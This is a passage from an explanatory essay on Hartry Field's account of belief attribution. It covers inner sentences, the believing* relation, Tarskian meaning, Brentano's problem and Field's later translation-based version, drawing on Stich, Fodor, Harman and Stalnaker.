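# Does believing something require a sentence in the head? Hartry Field's account of belief attribution

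## What does a belief report say, and why is that a problem for a physical account of the mind?

A belief report is a statement, of the form "X believes that p", about what someone takes to be true. Philosophers have found it hard to explain what makes such reports true, even though people use them every day and rarely have trouble understanding them. The American philosopher Hartry Field proposed in his 1978 paper *Mental Representation* that a person believes something by standing in a psychological relation to a sentence inside the head that has the right meaning. He was responding to a problem about how beliefs fit into a physical world, which arises from the grammar of ordinary belief reports.

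Philosophers use "belief" more broadly than most people do. According to the entry *Belief* (2006) in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is roughly the attitude people have whenever they take something to be true. People can believe mundane things, such as that a coffee mug is on the desk, without thinking about them at the moment, and calling these beliefs doesn't imply any doubt.

### The parts of a report

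The report "Anna believes that the bridge is closed" has a believer (Anna), an attitude (believing) and a that-clause ("that the bridge is closed"), which specifies what Anna believes. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. Ben may believe the same thing, Anna may merely hope that the bridge is closed, or she may believe that the ferry is running.

*Propositions as Objects of the Attitudes* (Buchanan and Grzankowski 2019) describes the usual view, on which a belief can be analyzed into a relation and an object, and the object is a proposition. A proposition is what a sentence expresses, treated as something separate from any sentence. "Snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" express the same proposition, which is why a German speaker who knows no English can agree with an English speaker about snow.

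In everyday speech, people distinguish a believer's state from what is believed. Stich (1983), in *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, gives the example of John, who believes that war builds character. Given John's schooling, his belief is to be expected, but what he believes is nonsense. "To be expected" describes John's state, while "nonsense" describes what he believes, which his students may come to believe too. Yet the two cannot differ in truth, since nobody can sensibly claim that John's belief is true while what he believes is false.

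What Anna believes has truth-conditions, the circumstances in which it would be true. Her belief is true if the bridge is closed and false if it is open, whatever her reasons for holding it. Whether there is more to a proposition than its truth-conditions is disputed. On the classical view, sentences that are true in exactly the same circumstances express the same proposition. Mellor (1984), in *Computational Psychology*, applies this to "it's raining" and a sentence that negates it four times. The negations cancel, so on the classical view both sentences express one proposition. But Mellor believed the short version without believing the long one until he had worked it out on his fingers. The problem is worse for mathematical beliefs. Stalnaker (1990), in *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, observes that someone may believe that seventeen is prime without believing that the angles of a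 Euclidean triangle add up to a straight angle, although both are true in all circumstances. Belief reports therefore seem to distinguish beliefs more finely than truth-conditions do.

A belief also has a functional role, which consists of its typical causes and effects. Anna's belief might come from seeing a barrier across the road, and together with her wish to get to work, it leads her to take the ferry. A belief's effects depend on the person's other beliefs and desires; as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, somebody who believes that it will rain takes an umbrella only if they also think umbrellas keep water off and would rather stay dry. Functional role distinguishes Anna's belief that the bridge is closed from Ben's hope that it is, since both concern the same circumstances.

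The same information can be stored in different formats. A highways office can record the closure as a line of text or as a red mark on a map of the town.

The last distinction needed is between using a sentence and mentioning it. Someone who warns a driver "The bridge is closed" uses the sentence to talk about a bridge. Someone who says that "The bridge is closed" has four words mentions the sentence to talk about the sentence itself. That-clauses look like use, but they behave in some ways like mention. Suppose that Bart is the president of Yale. If Bart is a spy, then the president of Yale is a spy. But David may believe that Bart is a spy without believing that the president of Yale is a spy, because he does not know who the president is. Stich compares this with writing on a blackboard. If somebody wrote "Bart is a spy" on the board, it does not follow that anybody wrote "The president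 of Yale is a spy" there.

If someone reporting a belief is mentioning a sentence, we should expect the inference about David to fail. This is a good reason to take sentences seriously as the objects of belief, but it is not a proof. Someone who takes propositions to be the objects of belief, and divides them finely enough, can also explain the failure by holding that the two that-clauses pick out different propositions.

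### Brentano's problem, as Field posed it

Taken literally, the report about Anna means that she stands in a relation to a proposition. Anna is a physical creature, but the proposition has no weight or location, and it presumably doesn't give off light or push anything. A physical account of the mind therefore has to explain how she can be related to it.

Field took this to be the problem that Franz Brentano, a nineteenth-century philosopher and psychologist, had raised about intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something. *Brentano's Thesis* (Moran, 1996) quotes Field's statement of the problem. Believing and desiring appear to relate people to non-linguistic things called propositions. Materialists hold that everything is physical, so if they accept this appearance, they must show that the relation is not "irreducibly mental". According to Field, Brentano thought nobody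 could show this. He also saw no way to understand belief except as a relation to a proposition, so he concluded that materialism is false.

Physical things can stand in relations to abstract ones. A metal bar at 20 degrees Celsius stands in a relation to the number 20, and this is unproblematic because physicists can explain in detail how the motion of the bar's particles determines which number it has on the scale. A materialist needs a similar explanation of how some set of physical facts about Anna matches her state with the proposition that the bridge is closed and with no other. The explanation must also allow the belief to affect what she does, since Anna apparently walks to the ferry because she believes this proposition.

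Stalnaker sketches how part of a physical account of belief might work without appealing to a nonphysical grasp of abstract objects. A state of an organism carries the information that P if the fact that P caused it and the organism would not have been in that state had P been false. Anna's state carries the information that the bridge is closed if the closure caused it and she would not have been in that state had the bridge been open. To allow for mistakes, Stalnaker adds that a state represents P when it would carry the information that P under normal conditions. For the state to be a belief, the information must also be available to guide what the organism does.

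In Mellor's rain example, any state that depends on its raining depends equally on the fourfold negation, because neither can be true without the other. An account built from such dependencies therefore connects a believer to a set of truth-conditions, and cannot by itself explain why she believes one of two equivalent things and not the other. Stalnaker accepts that this needs an explanation and looks for it outside the content of the belief. The difficulty for the materialist is that the relation that is easiest to describe physically connects believers only to coarse propositions, while ordinary reports seem to require finer ones.

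The problem Field attributes to Brentano was probably not Brentano's. Moran argues that Brentano never held that materialism is false, nor that intentionality relates people to propositions, and he traces the familiar reading to the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Crane, in *Brentano's concept of intentional inexistence*, agrees that Field's attribution has little to do with what Brentano wrote. In his *Psychology from an Empirical Standpoint* of 1874, Brentano wanted a test for telling mental phenomena from physical ones, and by "physical phenomena" he meant appearances such as colours and sounds, which exist only in the mind. Crane takes his claim that every mental act contains an object to mean literally that the object exists in the act. Brentano was not concerned with physicalism in the modern sense. Field's problem is still called Brentano's, but it does not depend on whether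 Brentano raised it.

### One predicate for each belief

One way to avoid this problem is to deny that believing is a relation. "Anna sneezes" describes Anna without relating her to anything. Perhaps "believes-that-the-bridge-is-closed" is likewise a single predicate, and the word "bridge" contributes no more to its meaning than "ridge" does to the meaning of "bridge". Each such predicate could stand for some physical condition of the believer, as "has a fever" does, and there would be no relation to a proposition to explain.

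This view is tidy, but it has trouble accounting for how many different beliefs we can report. Almost any English sentence can follow "Anna believes that", and there is no longest English sentence. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued that nobody could learn such a language unless its sentences were built from a limited stock of parts. According to the entry *Donald Davidson* in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he reasoned that unless speakers can work out the meaning of every sentence in finitely many steps from a finite base, there will always be sentences they do not understand, however many they have mastered. A reader understands "Anna believes that the bridge is closed because a heron has nested on it" at once, presumably without having met it before. If everything after "Anna" were one unstructured predicate, the reader would have to learn it from scratch, as one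 learns "sneezes", and knowing what herons and bridges are would not help.

The logical links among beliefs are a second difficulty. If Maggie thinks that Tibet has no pandas, and John thinks only that the north of Tibet has none, Maggie's belief entails John's. Stich notes that such relations between beliefs parallel those between the sentences in the that-clauses. Beliefs also seem to cause one another along the same lines. Someone who believes that all Italians love pasta, and then learns that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, will likely come to believe that everyone at the party loves pasta. The same pattern holds for any beliefs of that form, whatever their subject. Unstructured predicates have no such form, so every link would be a separate fact, and there are endlessly many of those too.

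The points so far are mostly about how people talk, but a parallel argument concerns the states inside the believer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary organism that enters one state when P is true and another when P and Q are both true, where the two states have nothing in common except what they indicate. All of a person's beliefs could conceivably be like this. But then each new belief would be a state built from none of the elements of earlier ones, and it would be puzzling that someone who can think that Mengzi repudiated Gaozi (both were ancient Chinese philosophers) can normally also think that Gaozi repudiated Mengzi. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor called the capacity to keep forming new thoughts productivity, and the link between the abilities to think related thoughts systematicity. Both follow naturally if the states have parts that can be recombined.

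This disposes of the crude version of the attempt to do without a relation, but there are more careful ones. In *Is Intentionality a Relation*, Bourget and Mendelovici (2024) discuss the view that contents are non-relational aspects of mental states, so that believing would be more like walking slowly than like holding a cup. According to Moran, Brentano, after whom the problem is named, ended up near this position. But a way of believing that corresponds to "the bridge is closed because a heron has nested on it" must still be built out of simpler ways of believing, or the same objections return.

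Sentences are obvious candidates for the objects of belief. They have parts, logical form and truth-conditions, and unlike propositions they can be physical things, such as chalk marks on a board or magnetic patterns on a tape. If Anna is related to a sentence-like representation inside her, which may not belong to any spoken language, the mystery about abstract objects seems more manageable. Philosophers call any such view a sentential account, and Field's is one. His account still needs an explanation of how the inner sentence comes to be about the bridge.

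### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Belief requires sentences in the head" can mean at least three things:

- (a) The concept of belief requires inner sentences, so that nothing without them could count as a believer.
- (b) Human believers do in fact have inner sentences, which serve as their beliefs.
- (c) A belief report says something about the believer's inner sentences.

Stich distinguishes (a) from (b). He explains that most defenders of mental sentences are offering a hypothesis about what beliefs are, continuous with science, rather than an analysis of the ordinary concept of belief. They treat facts about ordinary talk as part of the evidence. Similarly, water is H2O, but people had the concept of water for thousands of years without any notion of hydrogen.

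The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy tests (a) with an alien called Rudolfo, who steps out of a spacecraft, becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan, and behaves in every way like his neighbours. Nobody knows what goes on inside his head, yet it seems natural to say that he believes a field goal is worth three points. If that would still be true after we discovered that he had no inner sentences, then (a) is false. People's intuitions about Rudolfo may differ, but scanning human brains would not settle the matter. Testing (b) does require evidence about human brains and behaviour, and intuitions about Rudolfo are irrelevant to it.

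Finding sentences in the head would not be enough to establish (b), either. Stich imagines a tiny screen inside the skull that displays an accurate, constantly updated list of everything its owner believes. If a surgeon could remove the screen without changing the owner's behaviour or stream of consciousness, the sentences on it would be a by-product of the beliefs. Sentences need the right functional role to be the beliefs or their objects. Some philosophers make stronger claims about inner sentences than (b) does. Speaks (2003), in *Three Views of Language & the Mind*, describes and rejects the view that a person's beliefs get their contents from representations in a private language, whose contents do not depend on the meanings of public words. One could accept (b) and still think that inner sentences get some of their meaning from the believer's public language.

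The two arguments against unstructured predicates are easy to confuse, but they bear on different claims in this list, and neither establishes (a). Davidson's argument about learning shows that the English predicate "believes that the bridge is closed" has meaningful parts, which is compatible with nearly anything going on in Anna. The argument from systematicity is about Anna herself, and it gives (b) some support, but only to the extent that sentences are the best candidates for structured states.

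Claim (c) is the one people most often accept by accident, but even if Anna's belief is an inner sentence, it does not follow that a report of her belief describes that sentence. Stalnaker distinguishes what is going on in the believer from what a report claims is going on there. He considers a strong version of (c), on which a report is false if the believer stores the information in a form relevantly different from that of the that-clause, and he thinks this version builds far more theory into reports than they contain. Suppose that Angus, who says without hesitation that Edinburgh is closer to Liverpool than to London and plans his journeys accordingly, stores his geography as a mental map. On the strong version, Angus would be wrong about what he believes, and so would everyone who had ever reported that belief. Stalnaker answers "Surely not", and it is hard to disagree. Rejecting the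 strong version does not refute (b), since Angus may have plenty of inner sentences about other things. It is also compatible with a weaker form of (c), on which a report conveys something about an inner sentence when there is one, but does not require that sentence's structure to match the reporter's words.

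## How does Field explain believing that p through an inner sentence?

In *Mental Representation*, Field puts a sentence between the believer and what she believes:

X believes that p if and only if there is a sentence S such that X believes* S and S means that p.

Field coined the starred verb. Believing* relates a person to a sentence inside that person, and is described without reference to what the sentence means. Only the last clause of the formula concerns meaning.

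This divides Brentano's problem into two smaller ones. The materialist must explain in physical terms what it is to believe* a sentence and how a sentence comes to mean that the bridge is closed, instead of explaining directly how Anna is related to a proposition. "Means that p" still looks like a relation to a proposition, but the thing related to it is now a sentence with parts, and logicians know a good deal about how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts.

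Jerry Fodor's account has the same structure. As *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire* describes it, a person believes that p when an inner sentence is in their "belief-box" and meets a further condition. The box is a metaphor, and saying that a sentence is in it means that the sentence does what beliefs do.

### What it takes to believe* a sentence

In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, Stich compares the brain, which has no visible writing in it, with cassette tapes of books, which contain sentences that nobody can find without a machine. For a brain to contain a sentence in this way, a code must match words with types of neural state, and relations between words (such as coming next) with relations between neural states. A series of neural states related in the right way is then a copy of the sentence. Stich doubts that anyone can say in general when a complicated neural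 state counts as such a copy, but the idea is at least intelligible.

Having a copy of a sentence in the head is not enough to believe* it. The sentences on Stich's removable screen were not beliefs because they lacked the right functional role. To show what they would need, Field imagines an "inference device" that scans a person's inner sentences and adds others that follow from them. If we covered up one of the premises and the conclusion then failed to appear, we would know that the covered sentence had contributed to the inference. Perception also adds sentences, and the stored sentences help produce action.

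A sentence can also have a role in desire. In an example from Gilbert Harman's *Is There Mental Representation?* (1978), Ned wants Paul to be in Pittsburgh and believes that Paul will be there if Ned holds a conference in the city, so Ned comes to want to hold the conference. The principle is that a desire that P, together with a belief that P if Q, can lead to a desire that Q. In Field's style, we could say that Ned desires* one sentence, believes* a conditional that contains it, and so comes to desire* the other part of the conditional.

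The principle describes believing* and desiring* each partly by what it does in combination with the other. Functionalists have a standard way to handle this apparent circularity. They write down all the principles together, including those about perception and action, and say that believing* and desiring* are whichever two physical relations jointly fit the whole list. If some pair of relations between Ned and his inner sentences fits, the materialist has what he needs for this part of the problem.

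These principles apply to sentences because of their form, and none of them mentions meaning. A machine can respond to form, and Stich points out that a digital computer does more or less this. So a materialist has a working model of the kind of thing the believe* half of the formula requires, even if he knows little about how brains do it.

### Beliefs that nobody has stored

Anna believes that no aardvark outweighs an aircraft carrier. She believed it last week too, although she had never thought about it. She also believes that no aardvark outweighs two aircraft carriers, or three, and so on without end. A brain cannot hold a separate sentence for each belief, so believing* a sentence can't simply be storing it.

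Field's solution is to count a person as believing the obvious consequences of her stored sentences as well as the stored sentences themselves. Anna presumably has stored sentences saying that aardvarks are about the size of a pig and that aircraft carriers are ships on which planes can land. Together with what she knows about how heavy large metal things are, these obviously imply that aircraft carriers are heavier than aardvarks.

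This goes further than saying that people can believe things they aren't thinking about at the moment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science calls such beliefs "standing", and they can have stored sentences of their own, whereas Anna's belief about aardvarks had none.

Much depends on what counts as obvious. As Stich remarks, mathematics would be much easier if people believed everything that follows from what they believe. Harman observes that almost everyone believes that 104 + 3 = 107, though few people have ever represented it. But hardly anyone believes that 104 × 37 = 3,848 before working it out, even though it follows just as surely from the rules of arithmetic. The difference is that people can reach the first result, in Harman's words, "without any real thought".

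So whether a sentence is obvious has to depend on how easily the believer gets to it from her stored sentences. That should suit a materialist, because a physical description of her brain could explain this ease. There will be borderline cases, such as whether an average adult believes that 104 + 38 = 142. I doubt that ordinary usage settles this, so it's no great objection that Field's account doesn't either.

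The first of two harder cases is a long proof in which every step is obvious given the steps before it. If people always believed* the obvious consequences of whatever they believe*, anyone who had stored the premises would believe* the conclusion. So Field's rule has to count only what is obvious from the stored sentences themselves, and can't be applied again to its own results.

The second case is someone who fails to draw a conclusion from two stored sentences. Suppose that Ben has stored the sentences "The museum closes on Mondays" and "Today is Monday." He walks to the museum and is surprised to find the door locked. The two sentences obviously imply that the museum is closed today, yet it seems wrong to say that Ben believed this as he walked there. It is better to say that a consequence counts as believed only if the believer would draw it when it mattered. One could reply instead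 that Ben did believe it and failed to use the belief, but this sounds like a way of saving the rule.

This response moves towards the view of Kaye (1990), for whom having a belief is being disposed to use an appropriate representation in reasoning and decision, rather than explicitly storing one. Anna is disposed to use a representation about aardvarks and aircraft carriers if the question comes up. Ben, on his way to the museum, was not disposed to use the representation that would have kept him at home. I think this handles both cases better than a rule about consequences, and it doesn't require any change to Field's formula. Believing* would still be a relation between a person and a sentence, but the person would not need to have stored the sentence beforehand.

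Harman raises an objection to his own view. If some beliefs don't need a stored sentence, why does any belief need one? He suggests that to say someone believes only implicitly that 104 + 3 = 107 is to deny that this belief is a real state of the person that could cause anything. We credit people with the belief because they answer correctly when asked. Perhaps all beliefs are like this, and consist only in the ability to respond appropriately in various situations.

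Harman considers the reply that an implicit belief is at least a disposition to form an explicit mental representation. He finds it unconvincing, because the disposition could just as well be to say something out loud. He accepts a weaker claim, that our best account of implicit beliefs is the commonsense one, on which they follow from explicit beliefs and explicit beliefs are among the causes of what people do. He calls the evidence for this "extremely weak". Field's account depends on the same assumption, at least in the version with consequences, since the other sentences must follow from some that are stored.

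### How the sentence gets its meaning

Lena speaks only German, and she believes that the Danube is longer than the Rhine. Let's suppose that the relevant sentence in her head is the German one, "Die Donau ist länger als der Rhein".

She believes* the sentence because of the role it plays in her thinking and behavior. She stored it when she looked at a school atlas. If she also has "Der Rhein ist länger als die Elbe" stored, she will readily infer "Die Donau ist länger als die Elbe", and if someone asks her in a quiz which of the two rivers is longer, she will name the Danube. So far we have said nothing about what any of these sentences mean.

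For meaning, Field relies on the method that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski developed in the 1930s for defining truth in formal languages. Applied to Lena's sentence, it starts from facts about the parts:

- "Die Donau" refers to the Danube.
- "Der Rhein" refers to the Rhine.
- "Ist länger als" applies to a pair of things when the first is longer than the second.

It then adds a rule for combining such parts. A sentence made up of a name, a predicate for pairs and another name is true if and only if the predicate applies to the things the names refer to, in that order. So Lena's sentence is true if and only if the Danube is longer than the Rhine. Both halves of the formula now hold, and an English speaker can truly report that Lena believes that the Danube is longer than the Rhine.

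We can also use the same four lines to work out when "Der Rhein ist länger als die Donau" is true, without any new facts about Lena. With a few more rules, the method covers an unlimited number of sentences. The negation of a sentence is true if and only if the sentence is not true. A sentence that joins two others with "and" is true if and only if both of them are. Sentences with "every" and "no" are more complicated, because we have to ask whether a phrase such as "x outweighs an aircraft carrier" is true of each thing that x might stand for, but the principle is similar.

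All of this takes for granted that "die Donau" refers to the Danube. In an earlier paper, *Tarski's Theory of Truth* (1972), Field had argued that Tarski left reference unexplained. Tarski's method defines reference by what amounts to a list that pairs each name with a thing. Field compared this with valence, the number that chemists use to describe how the atoms of an element combine with others. One could "define" valence by listing each element with its number. The list might be accurate, but it would not show that valence is a physical property. Chemists showed this by explaining each element's valence in terms of the structure of its atoms. A materialist needs a similar explanation of why names refer to the things they do.

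The obvious way to explain what a word refers to is by its causes. Lena picked up the word "Donau" from her teacher, who had picked it up from somebody else, and the chain presumably goes back to people who lived beside the river and named it. Every link in the chain is a physical event. Field thought that causal theories of this kind, which Saul Kripke and others were then developing, were the right beginning, but they leave some questions open. The chain also passes through a teacher and an atlas, and it isn't obvious why the word refers to the river and not to one of those. And the chain for "longer than" doesn't lead back to any single object.

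Still, Field's account clearly improves on accounts of belief that could not tell "it's raining" from Mellor's version with four negations. Field links the parts of a sentence to things in the world and derives the sentence's truth-conditions from those links. The two rain sentences have the same truth-conditions, but the derivation applies the negation rule four times for the longer sentence and never for the shorter. Stich reports a suggestion by the philosopher William Lycan that two sentences might count as alike in meaning only if the same procedure gives them the same truth-conditions. If "means that p" is read this way, the formula allows Mellor to believe the short sentence and not the long one.

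It doesn't deal with every such case. "Mark Twain" and "Samuel Clemens" refer to the same man, so "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" and "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri" have the same truth-conditions, and the procedure for working them out is also the same. A reader who has never heard of Clemens may believe* the first and not the second. If meaning is only a matter of reference and structure, the formula implies that this reader believes that Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri. Some philosophers are willing to accept this, but most people would hesitate. In a 1977 paper, Field had argued that meaning depends on a sentence's role in thinking as well as on what its parts refer to. That would separate the two beliefs, but it would also make it harder for sentences in different heads to mean the same thing.

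Another way to explain the meaning half starts from the whole person rather than from the reference of particular words. According to *Varieties of Interpretationism about Belief and Desire*, Robert Williams holds that someone has a core belief that p when they are in an inner state that plays the role of a belief and the interpretation that makes them most rational assigns that state the content that p. Like Field, Williams separates the role of a state from its content, so one could reject Field's treatment of meaning and keep his treatment of believing*.

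Field later gave up the project of explaining reference physically. Koons (2003), reviewing Field's collection *Truth and the Absence of Fact*, describes him as moving from the "hyper-realist" of the Tarski paper to a "Quinean anti-realist". W. V. Quine had doubted that any facts settle exactly what words refer to. Field's later version of the account uses translation in place of meaning.

### Could functional role do the whole job?

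Field's account needs a second half, explaining what the sentence means, because he denied that a sentence's functional role determines its meaning. Fodor disagreed with him on that point.

Fodor held that everyone thinks in the same inner code. On his view, when an English speaker says that Otto believes that it's raining, this means roughly that Otto has in his head the same inner sentence that typically causes English speakers to say "It's raining". Otto speaks only German and would say "Es regnet". This account doesn't appear to need a theory of reference, but it does need a way to tell when sentences in two heads are the same, and Stich shows that we can't tell by their shape.

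Suppose that everybody has one of Stich's screens, that the sentences on it now have the functional role of beliefs, and that they look like English. Whenever it starts to snow, "It's raining" appears on Otto's screen. He opens his umbrella when the screen shows "It's snowing", but not when it shows "It's raining". His screen also includes "Rain is white", and he expresses his "It's raining" belief by saying "Es schneit". Clearly, Otto believes that it's snowing. If we went by the shape of his inner sentence, we would have to say that he believes it's raining.

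We could say that in Otto's code the shape "rain" stands for snow, but there is always some other code in which it stands for sleet, or for anything else we like. We need a reason to prefer one code to the others, and Stich considers two. We might count Otto's sentence as "It's snowing" because it has the same causes and effects in him as "It's snowing" has in us, or because of its content, since it is true when it's snowing. In Otto's case both tests give the same answer. Fodor thought that they nearly always do, "plus or minus a bit", while Field and several others thought that their answers diverge.

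I think Field was right about this, and a simple example shows why. Anna and Ben each think "I'm late", and each starts to run. The sentence plays the same role in both of them. But each person's sentence is true if that person is late, so its role inside them doesn't determine whom it is about. That depends on whose head the sentence is in, which is a fact about how it is connected to the world.

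The example also has an awkward consequence for explaining how what Anna believes can affect what she does. The role of their inner sentences is enough to explain why Anna and Ben both run, and what the sentences mean doesn't seem to add anything. Stich concludes that although beliefs as we ordinarily think of them are roughly inner sentences sorted by their content, beliefs sorted this way will have no place in a mature science of the mind. Someone who accepts Field's formula doesn't have to go this far. Anna is usually right about things like whether the bridge is closed, so we can learn about the bridge by finding out what she believes. To learn this from her inner sentence, we have to know what it means, and we can't work that out from its functional role alone.

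### Why the account needs sentences

The formula allows S to be a single unstructured mark, with one such mark for each thing a person can believe. Field requires S to have structure because of the half of the formula about meaning. With unstructured marks, the materialist would need a separate physical explanation of why each mark means what it does. This would be the list of valences again, but infinite. If the marks have recurring parts, he has to explain only what a limited stock of parts refers to, and Tarski's rules then determine what the whole marks mean.

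The argument supports the fairly modest claim that inner representations must have parts that refer to things or apply to them, and that these parts must combine in ways that determine when the whole representation is true. The parts need not be words with sounds, and they need not follow the grammar of any spoken language.

Harman argues more directly that beliefs have structure, and his argument is close to the one from systematicity. He holds that a state representing Paul's being in Pittsburgh must share one element with other states about Paul and another with other states about being in Pittsburgh. Explanations of what people do, such as the one about Ned and his conference, also assume that a belief can have the structure of a conditional.

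Harman also claims that some human thought is in the language the thinker speaks. He gives four reasons. People who learn a second language eventually stop translating and begin to "think in" it. Learning a new theory in physics seems inseparable from learning its vocabulary. Giving things arbitrary labels changes how we perceive them, apparently at once. And in conversation, people mostly think out loud rather than plan what they say. All this would make sense if learning a language added it to the system we think with.

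None of these points is decisive, and Harman doesn't claim that they are. If we translated from an inner code into English quickly enough, it would feel just like thinking out loud. He also allows that much, perhaps most, of our thinking is not in language.

Fodor, by contrast, argued that the inner code must exist before a person's first language. His main reason was that a child can't learn that "Hund" applies to dogs unless she can already represent dogs, because otherwise she could not form the hypothesis that this is what the word means. Since nobody could have learned this earlier system in the same way, he concluded that it is innate. He also argued that the best available psychology explains perception and reasoning by operations on inner representations, and so presupposes some such system. As Stich describes the view, a Korean who believes that dry food is good for people is related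 to the same inner sentence as Aristotle was when he believed it, even though Aristotle spoke Greek.

Field's formula is compatible with thinking in either a public language or an innate code, but the choice affects how hard it is to explain meaning. If Lena thinks in German, her inner word "Donau" can get its reference from the history of the public word. If she thinks in an innate code, that history doesn't directly explain why a symbol in the code refers to the river. But someone who thinks in a public language needs more than strings of words. "Old men and women" can mean that both the men and the women are old, or only that the men are, and a person may believe something about one group and not the other. This is presumably why Harman's proposal, as Stich describes it, may pair each sentence with a diagram of its grammatical structure.

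### How strong is the requirement?

Field's account is a version of the earlier claim (b), that human believers in fact have inner sentences which serve as their beliefs. In the passage that Moran quotes, Field asks what a materialist must show about a relation that people really seem to stand in. Field uses the formula to explain what this relation consists in, not to define the word "believes". His argument for structure is about what a physical explanation would need, and people can talk about belief without knowing that. So there is no good reason to attribute (a), the claim about the concept of belief, to him.

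The phrase "if and only if" makes the formula sound stronger than (b). If it covers every possible X, the formula implies that nothing without inner sentences believes anything. If we looked inside Rudolfo, the alien tax lawyer, and found no inner sentences, anyone who still wanted to call him a believer would have to give up the unrestricted formula. But this would hardly matter to the argument with Brentano. An explanation of how birds fly doesn't fail just because helicopters fly differently. Similarly, a materialist who could explain how human beings come to have beliefs about bridges would have answered the challenge as it applies to us.

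The formula doesn't commit Field to (c) either. When an English speaker reports what Lena believes, the report is true because of a German sentence that the reporter may never have heard, but it doesn't follow that the report is about that sentence. The later version of the account, which brings in the reporter's own words, is much closer to (c).

According to Stich, Field tentatively sided with Harman in taking the objects of belief to be sentences of the believer's own language. Stich adds that this makes it less clear what to say about "beasts and babies". But Field's formula requires only a sentence in some internal system of representation, so it could also cover creatures that have no language. Harman considers an argument that animals and infants must have such a system, since they have beliefs but no language to express them in. He isn't sure that the argument works, because some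 philosophers deny that animals and infants have beliefs in the full sense. To apply Field's formula to a dog, we would have to find out whether anything in the dog has parts that refer to things and also plays the role of a belief, and we are unlikely to learn that by watching the dog wait at the door.

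## Can a belief report be explained as a translation into the reporter's own words?

Field's 1978 formula left the materialist owing a physical explanation of reference. Field later stopped looking for one and rewrote the half of the formula that mentions meaning:

X believes that p if and only if X believes* some sentence that translates as my sentence "p".

"My" refers to whoever makes the report. If an English speaker reports Lena's belief, Lena's German sentence must translate as the speaker's sentence "The Danube is longer than the Rhine". The second half of the formula now relates one sentence to another instead of relating a sentence to a proposition.

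Field developed this idea over more than twenty years, beginning with *Deflationist Views of Meaning and Content* (1994). In *Attributions of meaning and content* (2001), he applied it to statements about what words mean and what people believe. In *Egocentric Content* (2017), he made it part of a general account of why people describe one another as having beliefs with contents.

### Truth without a theory of reference

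The change began with Field's view of truth. Deflationists hold that calling the sentence "Snow is white" true says no more than that snow is white. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Deflationary Theory of Truth* gives Quine's version, in which "true" is a device for disquotation, meaning that adding it to a quoted sentence cancels the quotation marks. The word is still useful because it lets people generalize. Without it, someone who thinks some of what Obama said was true, but can't remember which parts, would have to string all his sentences together with "or".

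Deflationists treat reference in the same way. "'David Ortiz' refers to David Ortiz" is trivial, and they see no hidden link between the name and the man for a theory to describe. In 1972 Field complained that a list of such statements explains reference no better than a list of valences explains valence. A deflationist can answer that chemists need valence to explain how atoms combine, while "refers" and "true" only let people say briefly what they could say at greater length. Field later recommended deflationism as a working hypothesis. *Truth and disquotation* quotes his reasoning that if it fails, philosophers will at least see more clearly where they need a richer notion of truth.

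Disquotation works only for sentences that the speaker understands. If calling the Polish sentence "Śnieg jest biały" true just cancels the quotation marks, what remains is a Polish sentence, so a person who knows no Polish doesn't understand the claim that it is true. According to *Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence*, Field dealt with this in 1994 by distinguishing a "pure" notion of truth, for one's own sentences, from an "extended" one. A foreign sentence is true in the extended sense if it translates into a sentence of one's own that is true in the pure sense. "Śnieg jest biały" translates as "Snow is white", and snow is white, so the Polish sentence is true in the extended sense.

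The new formula for belief treats meaning the way the extended notion treats truth. Lena's sentence means that the Danube is longer than the Rhine because it translates as a sentence the reporter already understands. The reporter can use her own sentence without a theory of how it came to be about rivers.

Field's later argument for this "egocentric" approach starts from statements such as "'dogs' as I use it means dogs", which are almost impossible to overturn. If saying what a word means is comparing it with a word of one's own, this is easy to explain, because the speaker is comparing the word with itself. But a causal theorist can also explain it. Whatever past causes have made "dogs" refer to, the speaker uses the same word at the end of the sentence, so the sentence is true. The security of such statements therefore favours Field's approach only slightly. He presents this as a starting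 point and rests his case more on whether the whole picture is attractive.

### What makes a translation good?

Field cannot require a good translation to preserve reference, because he would then need the theory he had given up. In 1994 he followed Quine in holding that the standards of translation can be broadly practical, and that several translations of the same sentence may be equally acceptable. By 2001 he had said more about what translators compare. According to Raimondi's *Against the Quotational Theory of Meaning Ascriptions* (2020), Field gives each word "meaning-characteristics", which include the inferences people make with sentences containing the word and the conditions in the world that typically lead them to accept such sentences. "Donau" and "Danube" match if German and English speakers reason with them in similar ways and use them in response to the same river. This leaves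 open how close the match has to be.

*Disquotation, Translation, and Context-Dependence* argues that a translation account still depends on reference. In its example, Maria gestures towards a woman at the bar of a crowded restaurant, Yoko Miwa, and says, "That woman is a great musician." Someone translating Maria's remark can use the same English words, but he has to point at somebody while he says them, and the right person is Yoko Miwa. The obvious reason is that Maria was talking about her, that is, referring to her.

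A deflationist can decline to put it like that. But some relation between Maria and Yoko Miwa must make Miwa the right person to point at. That relation can't be that Maria pointed at her, because people can refer to someone as "that woman" without pointing. Anyone who finds such a relation, and can describe it without mentioning translation, seems to have found the physical basis of reference after all. Remarks like Maria's are not unusual. "Every bottle is empty" almost never means that every bottle in the world is empty, so a translator has to know which bottles the speaker had in mind.

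Field suggested that a person could translate such remarks into their own inner language, which may contain no words like "that". This doesn't help much, since the translator would still have to know whom Maria was talking about. The same goes for beliefs. When Anna thinks "I'm late", Ben has to report it as the belief that she is late, and this is correct because the thought was Anna's.

The argument shows that good translation depends on how people are connected to things around them, but it is less clear that one relation connects every word with what it refers to. Translating "that woman" well may depend on where Maria was looking, while translating "Donau" well may depend on a history of use that goes back centuries. A deflationist could accept that translators rely on many such facts and still deny that these facts add up to a single relation called reference. Field's new formula therefore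 saves the materialist less work than it seems to. Although he no longer has to find the physical nature of reference, he must still say which physical facts make one translation better than another.

### Why "brother" has to mean what it actually means

Field's analysis of belief reports follows the pattern of simpler statements such as "'Bruder' (in German) means brother". Raimondi points out that "brother" has an odd role here. If the speaker were mentioning the word, the statement would be false, because the meaning of "Bruder" is not an English word. But the speaker isn't using the word normally either. This is clearer in "'Procrastinate' means to put things off". If its last words had their normal use, the statement would be that a verb intends to delay something.

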